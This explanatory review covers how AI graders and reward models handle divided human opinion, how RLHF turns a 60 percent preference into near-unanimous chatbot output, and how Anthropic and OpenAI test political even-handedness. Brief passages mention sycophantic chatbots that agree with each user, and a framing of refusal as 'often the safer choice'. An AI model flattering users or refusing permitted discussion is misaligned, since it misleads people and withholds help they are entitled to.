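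A model ten times as large was about 21 percent closer to people, because $10^{-0.10}$ is about 0.79. Halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size explained half of the variation between models on a logarithmic scale. Models that reasoned at length were closer to people, especially among the smaller models. Newer models were no closer than older ones of the same size, but nearly all the models came out in 2024 or 2025. The sizes of the commercial models are estimates.

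A small $D$ doesn't guarantee accurate vote shares. Suppose people spare the younger person 90 percent of the time in half of the scenarios and 50 percent of the time in the rest. A model that does so 70 percent of the time in every scenario has the same average effect of age, but it is 20 points off in each one. $D$ also combines errors about which factors matter with errors from being too extreme. If 70 percent of people always spare the younger person, age changes the chance of being spared from 30 to 70 percent, an effect of 0.4. A model that never spares the older person has an effect of 1. It favors the same side as the public but is far too certain. Larger models could be closer to people because they have learned which factors matter to people, because they are less extreme, or both.

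### Does training to reason help?

Language models can learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. This training may teach them to look for a single right answer where there is none. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (EACL 2026), Ni, Fan and colleagues compared such models from the DeepSeek-R1 series with counterparts trained on human preferences, at five sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters. They asked the models to predict what share of annotators would choose each label. The labels concerned hate speech, emotions in online posts, and which of two chatbot replies was more helpful. None of the tasks was about political opinion as such.

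On 200 items per dataset where annotators were closely divided, the reasoning-trained models came closer than the preference-trained models to the share of annotators choosing each answer in only 18 percent of 50 matched comparisons. On 1,000 random items per dataset, most of which had broad agreement, they came closer in 62 percent. The preference-trained models did better when prompted to think step by step, so reasoning in itself didn't cause the weaker results on divided items.

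The next table gives the average distance between predicted and actual shares on the closely divided items, for prompts without examples. Each language-model row is an average over the five model sizes. ModernBERT is a small model that the researchers trained on thousands of human labels.

| Method | Helpfulness | Hate speech | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Ambiguous emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
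| Preference-trained, direct answer | 0.272 | 0.233 | 0.294 | 0.279 | 0.223 |
| Preference-trained, step by step | 0.202 | 0.207 | 0.237 | 0.217 | 0.193 |
| Reasoning-trained | 0.240 | 0.222 | 0.260 | 0.261 | 0.246 |
| ModernBERT | 0.094 | 0.246 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.138 |

The reasoning-trained models did worse than the step-by-step versions on all five datasets but better than the direct answers on four. The case against them is therefore less clear than it seems from the 18 percent figure.

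The researchers included an item in this set only if its minority share was between one third and one half, so a constant forecast of 0.5 can't be off by more than 0.167 on any item. Every language model's average error in the table is larger than that. The researchers also scored the forecasts on the same votes they had used to choose the items, which favours models that stay closer to one half. This may account for part of the difference between the closely divided items and the random ones.

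Two practical results are more solid. On the divided items, asking a model to state the share worked better in 98 percent of comparisons than asking ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. But asking repeatedly was better at identifying the majority's label, and with that method the reasoning-trained models also beat the preference-trained ones. This may explain why reasoning helped in the Moral Machine study and not here. Reasoning can make a model better at finding the popular choice without making it better at predicting how many people will reject it.

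The helpfulness data most resemble a grader's usual work, and on these data the models could barely predict which random pairs would divide people. The correlation between predicted and actual disagreement averaged between 0.14 and 0.18 without examples in the prompt, and adding five examples lowered it.

### Right amount of doubt, wrong place

A new kind of language model became widely available in September and October 2026. These models, which providers call decision models, return a probability for each option of a question instead of text. A developer could easily use one as a grader.

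In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested 14 decision models and 47 ordinary language models on a 68-item survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. For 100 of the employees, each model received eleven facts about the person, such as age, education and position, and had to answer as that person would. The researchers scored the forecasts with the ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule that penalizes a near miss on a rating scale less than a distant one.

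Their baseline was how often the other 163 employees had chosen each rating. All 14 decision models did 6 to 55 percent worse than this baseline, with a median of 20 percent. Giving every rating the same probability was 42 percent worse. For 31 of the ordinary language models, the researchers built forecasts from about 20 repeated answers per person, and these were 41 to 104 percent worse than the baseline.

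The repeated answers varied much too little, with a median entropy of 0.32, compared with 1.36 for the employees' actual answer frequencies. The decision models expressed about the right amount of uncertainty overall, with a median entropy of 1.37, but centred it on the wrong ratings. Entropy alone would not have revealed this error. Most of the decision models' error remained when the researchers gave every person the same average forecast, so the models were mainly wrong about employees in general, not about how they differed from one another.

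Personal facts did little to improve predictions. A regression on the same eleven facts, fitted to the 163 other employees, improved on the baseline by only 1.0 percent. The decision models ranked people about as well as this regression did, but they exaggerated the differences between them. When the researchers mixed each model's forecast with the employees' answer frequencies, the best mixtures gave the model a weight of only 5 to 25 percent and performed about as well as the regression. A modest sample of votes was therefore more useful for forecasting these answers than any of the models.

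That may not carry over to US politics. Language models were trained on far more text about American views on abortion than about the attitudes of Lithuanian employees, and party predicts a person's opinion on gun control better than job title predicts engagement at work. The belief-grouped models described earlier came fairly close to US survey results, but only after training on votes. The researchers added the forecast scores after seeing their first results and present them as exploratory. The main run of all 14 decision models cost $1.27, so most of the cost of repeating the test on political questions would be the votes.

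## Whether a grader should match public opinion, and what training does with the match

With enough votes, a team could build a grader whose forecasts match public opinion on abortion or assisted dying. Whether developers should want one is partly a moral question, but standard training also creates a mathematical problem. Even if the grader accurately forecasts that 60 percent of people prefer an answer, training can produce a chatbot that gives that answer 98 percent of the time.

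### The case for reporting the split

The argument for matching has four steps:

1. Graders shape chatbots that people of every political view use.
2. On some moral and political questions, reasonable people disagree.
3. A grader that hides this disagreement imposes one side's view on everyone else.
4. On such questions, a grader should therefore report how opinion splits.

The first step leaves open whose opinions count, and that choice can decide the result. Americans and Russians, for instance, split very differently on the survey question about democracy and the economy. Pooling the two countries still requires someone to decide how much weight each gets. Every grader has this problem. One trained on the votes of a few hundred contractors also represents a population, though nobody would have picked it on purpose. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) repeats the charge that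 developers pass off their own unrepresentative values as universal. If a forecast is labeled with its population, people can at least see whose opinion it describes.

One objection to the second step is that some questions that divide people have well-evidenced answers. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, note that typical respondents in rich countries underestimate how many of the world's children are vaccinated. As with the question about New York and Rome, a grader could correctly predict that people will prefer a wrong answer, and a chatbot trained with that grader could still learn the error. Kazeev and Phan want developers to train for competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to allow for differing values only within those limits.

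A defender of matching can accept most of this and use the vote share only where there is no agreed right answer. But many political questions mix facts and values. Whether to raise the minimum wage depends on how many jobs would be lost and on how much those losses matter compared with higher pay. Someone has to separate the facts from the values, and Kazeev and Phan note that people often confuse moral claims with factual ones.

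The third step assumes that imposing one side is wrong, but a majority can be unjust to a minority. Suppose 80 percent of a population prefers an answer that defends denying a religious group equal rights. Few people would object if a developer overruled that majority. Hiding the split wouldn't protect the group, because a grader trained on majority labels would move from an 80 percent preference for that answer towards 100. Protecting the group requires a rule about what the chatbot may say, whatever the majority prefers. The third step therefore holds only for disagreements within such limits.

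Finally, a grader can report that 60 percent of people prefer an answer without implying that they are right, since a poll does not settle what is right. The number may not even show what people think a chatbot should tell others, because, as *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* observes, pairwise choices don't separate personal preferences from views about the public good.

Within these limits, the argument supports reporting how opinion splits in a named population, but it doesn't show that a developer should reward answers in proportion to the votes they receive. A pollster can report that 60 percent of voters favour a candidate without suggesting that 60 percent of newspapers should endorse her.

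### How 60 percent becomes 98 percent

A calibrated grader doesn't guarantee a balanced chatbot. If a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, a lead of 51 to 49 counts as much as a lead of 99 to 1. Reinforcement learning without a penalty has the same result. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the average reward is highest when the chatbot always gives the top-scoring answer.

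The usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model makes the result less extreme. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y) \, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

A policy here is the set of probabilities with which the chatbot gives each answer. With two answers and a calibrated Bradley-Terry grader, $e^{r_A - r_B}$ equals $v/(1-v)$, where $v$ is the vote share for A. The chatbot's odds of giving A rather than B are then

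$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \left(\frac{v}{1-v}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model gives both answers equally often and 60 percent of people prefer A, so the odds among people are 1.5 to 1. With a penalty weight of 1, the chatbot also gives A 60 percent of the time. With a weight of 0.1, its odds of giving A are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so it gives A about 98 percent of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically use weights between 0.01 and 0.1.

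| People who prefer A | Chatbot gives A, weight 1 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

The result of training depends only on the score divided by the penalty weight. A calibrated grader with a weight of 0.1 therefore produces the same chatbot as a grader with score gaps ten times too large and a weight of 1. Under the usual weights, the chatbot would match the public only if the grader's gaps were 10 to 100 times smaller than a calibrated grader's.

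These figures are for training that reaches its optimum. Developers often stop earlier, which leaves the chatbot less extreme, but Xiao and colleagues point out that stopping early only slows the movement towards a biased target.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which training almost entirely ignores minority preferences. A small penalty weight is one cause, but they emphasize the starting model more. If 60 percent of people prefer A and the starting model gives A nine times as often as B, the trained chatbot gives A 93 percent of the time, even with a weight of 1. If the starting model instead gives B nine times as often as A, the trained chatbot gives A only 14 percent of the time, so the collapse can also suppress the majority's answer.

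In a test of how lopsided starting models are, two small language models wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts. The starting model often made one response overwhelmingly more probable than the other, while the reward model's forecasts were more evenly spread. Length may explain this, because each additional word multiplies a response's probability by another number below 1.

Collapse can also favour a balanced answer. In the earlier example about abortion, 60 percent of people preferred answer A, which argued for one side, to answer B, which described both, but the best-fitting scores put B slightly ahead. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give each of the three answers, training on these scores with a penalty weight of 0.1 makes it give B about 81 percent of the time.

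Majority (hard) labels would reverse the order. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that taking the majority's verdict on each pair before fitting the scores ranks answers by how many of these contests they win, which is Copeland's voting rule. Answer A, the partisan one, wins both of its contests and comes first, whereas soft labels favour the balanced answer. The survey also mentions the classic complaint that the Borda count rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

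### Making the chatbot match the grader

To prevent collapse, Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty with one that depends only on the chatbot's own probabilities. Training then maximises the average of

$$r(y) - \ln \pi(y).$$

The second term rewards variety, because an answer earns more when the chatbot gives it less often. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}},$$

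since the average above equals a constant minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. With two answers and a calibrated grader, the chatbot gives A 60 percent of the time whatever the starting model did. The researchers prove that this is the only penalty with this property, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum.

The method at first produced gibberish, because meaningless strings of words vastly outnumber sensible ones and nothing in the new objective keeps the chatbot close to ordinary language. One trained model filled an answer with the word "thank". The researchers therefore applied the new penalty only to responses that the starting model found reasonably likely, and kept the usual penalty for the rest.

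They tested this version on general helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, measuring the divergence between the chatbot's relative probabilities for two responses and the reward model's forecast. For Llama-2-7B, the divergence fell from 2.23 under standard training to 1.57. Across two models and three scalings of the reward, the best version reduced it by 13 to 41 percent. The match is still poor, since a chatbot that always gave the majority's answer on a 60 to 40 split would have a divergence of only 0.51. The Llama model's answers also became less varied by the researchers' measure of entropy, which fell from 1.05 to 0.79. They did not compare the results with human vote shares.

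Even a perfect match would apply to individual texts rather than to the positions they express. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the chatbot can write one version of A and three versions of B, all three with the same score. Matching gives A a weight of 1.5 and each version of B a weight of 1, so the chatbot gives answer A only a third of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* calls such near-duplicates clones and warns that their number reflects how a developer sampled and filtered the answers as much as what people prefer.

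### Later attempts to preserve the split

Slocum and colleagues split the usual penalty into two parts. One rewards variety, with a weight $\alpha$, and the other keeps the chatbot close to the starting model, with a weight $\beta$. When two answers start out equally likely, the chatbot's odds are

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \left(\frac{v}{1-v}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

When opinion splits 60 to 40 in favour of A, the trained model gives A 98 percent of the time if $\alpha$ is 0.1, 88 percent if it is 0.2, 69 percent if it is 0.5 and 60 percent if it is 1. A developer can therefore choose how far to favour the majority. In tests on a language model with 7 billion parameters, this method increased variety with less loss of text quality than the usual approach of sampling less probable words.

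The method still worked best somewhere between the standard setting and full proportionality (an $\alpha$ of 1), and quality fell at high values of $\alpha$. Slocum and colleagues suggest that this is partly due to noisy labels. Raters disagreed on 37 percent of comparisons in their training data, and much of that disagreement may have been random error, which favouring the majority helps to correct. A chatbot that matched every split would also give a wrong answer as often as raters mistakenly preferred it. Xiao and colleagues therefore want matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer.

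Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, uses no scores and instead trains a chatbot to do as well as possible in head-to-head comparisons against any rival. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* shows that such a chatbot mixes its answers when no answer beats all the others. In the earlier example of a town's budget, where majorities formed a cycle, it would give each of the three answers a third of the time. But when people prefer A to B by 60 to 40, the chatbot always gives A. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, prove that changing the payoffs in this contest can't fix the problem in general, because no smooth payoff rule guarantees that the chatbot's answers will match a chosen distribution.

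Two papers from 2026 trace mode collapse to maximising average reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes correcting for how often a model already produces each outcome. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) summarises the argument that, without a correction, frequent outcomes get a stronger learning signal and become even more frequent. It also aims to make outcomes appear in proportion to their rewards.

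To match opinion, proportional sampling would need to use the exponential of the Bradley-Terry score as its reward. If it used raw scores instead, with 1.405 for A and 1.000 for the other answer, the chatbot would give A 58 percent of the time. Adding ten to both scores would change this to 51 percent, although the grader's forecast would still be 60 percent.

### What to do with a known split

A developer who knows how opinion splits doesn't have to reproduce the split in the chatbot's answers. Kazeev and Phan summarise three kinds of pluralism that Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished in 2024. Overton pluralism presents a range of reasonable views, distributional pluralism matches the population's mix of views across many answers, and steerable pluralism lets a user choose a perspective. A chatbot can also decline to answer or give one neutral answer. The table applies these options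 to 100 users who ask about assisted dying, 60 of whom are in favour.

| Use | What the users get | What the vote share is for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several views | All 100 see both sides | Deciding which views to include | False balance on factual questions |
| Sampling | About 60 get the case for, 40 the case against | Setting the proportions | Each user sees one side |
| Adapting to the user | Each gets the case for their own side | Little, once the user's view is known | Flattery and echo chambers |
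| Abstaining | Nobody gets an answer | Finding the divided questions | Unhelpfulness |
| Neutral answer | All 100 get the same balanced answer | Finding the divided questions | Hidden slant in the framing |

Sampling is the only use that requires an accurate vote share, and it works poorly for political questions. If users split 60 to 40 and each prefers their own side's answer, a chatbot that samples at those rates without knowing each user's side gives $0.6^2 + 0.4^2$, or 52 percent, of users the answer they prefer. Giving everyone the majority's answer would satisfy 60 percent. Halpern and colleagues, who proposed the voting ensembles of reward models, recommend sampling mainly for creative work such as stories and images.

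Adapting to the user would satisfy nearly everyone, but *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) warns that a chatbot that agrees with each user can hide disagreement from all of them. A developer might satisfy every political group equally well this way without any user ever seeing an opposing argument.

*CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) has a classifier abstain when its probabilities are far from a second model's estimate of how people would vote. If the classifier gives "offensive" 95 percent and the estimated vote share is 60 percent, the distance is 35 points and it might abstain. If it also gives 60 percent, the distance is zero and it answers with the majority's label, even though people disagree. The paper therefore also tests a version that counts the classifier's own uncertainty as a reason to abstain. The method did about as well as existing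 ones at detecting hate speech, and better at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

A grader could abstain during training by giving both answers the same score. Under the formula for the best policy, equal scores leave the starting model's preference unchanged, so a chatbot that argued for one side 90 percent of the time would keep doing so rather than become neutral.

Halpern and colleagues doubt that their ensembles should decide what a chatbot says about highly contested issues. They don't want it to mirror the population on these issues, and consider a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, "often the safer choice". They add that too many refusals make a chatbot less useful and that a seemingly neutral answer can be slanted. On a question like assisted dying, then, a vote share may be most useful for showing that the answer should be balanced. This requires much less precision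 than sampling, since it hardly matters whether the split is 60 to 40 or 55 to 45.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI measure even-handedness

Two leading laboratories have published tests of political balance, and neither aims to match public opinion. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines even-handedness as treating opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. It pursues this through standing instructions and through reinforcement learning that rewards responses showing a set of written character traits. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal.

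The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mainly from US politics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing sides, such as an essay for each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judges whether the chatbot helped both sides equally well. The scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Anthropic's *election safeguards update* reports scores for two later models, 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6.

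A chatbot can score high without balancing each answer, because it passes if it writes an equally persuasive essay for each side on request. The test is therefore closest to steerable pluralism, though it has separate measures for opposing views and refusals. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in only 46 percent of its responses, the highest figure Anthropic gives for any model.

The test's results also depend on the grader. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92 percent of the even-handedness judgements, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent. The two models were consistent, but they could share a bias. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The researchers could not set exactly equivalent confidence thresholds for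 the two models because they took Claude's judgements from its next-word probabilities and GPT-5's from its written output.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better, on five kinds of bias:

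- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering one side when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing to discuss politics without good reason

OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for political bias than its earlier models, the worst of which scored 0.138. Strongly worded liberal prompts produced more bias than strongly worded conservative ones. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses to real users show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because people rarely ask slanted political questions. OpenAI set the standard of objectivity itself, by writing reference answers to guide the grading rules. The rules are strict enough that even these answers didn't score zero.

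A chatbot that argued for assisted dying in 60 percent of conversations and against it in the rest would match the public in the example above, but OpenAI's test would penalise its one-sided answers. A chatbot that always gave the same balanced answer should do well on the test however opinion was split. Preference collapse onto that answer would then be harmless or even useful.

Both companies rely on a language model to grade answers for balance. OpenAI's *intellectual freedom by design* mentions feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum, but these are not a vote on particular answers. Stray and colleagues came closer to such a vote by asking people on both sides of an issue whether they approved of the same answer.
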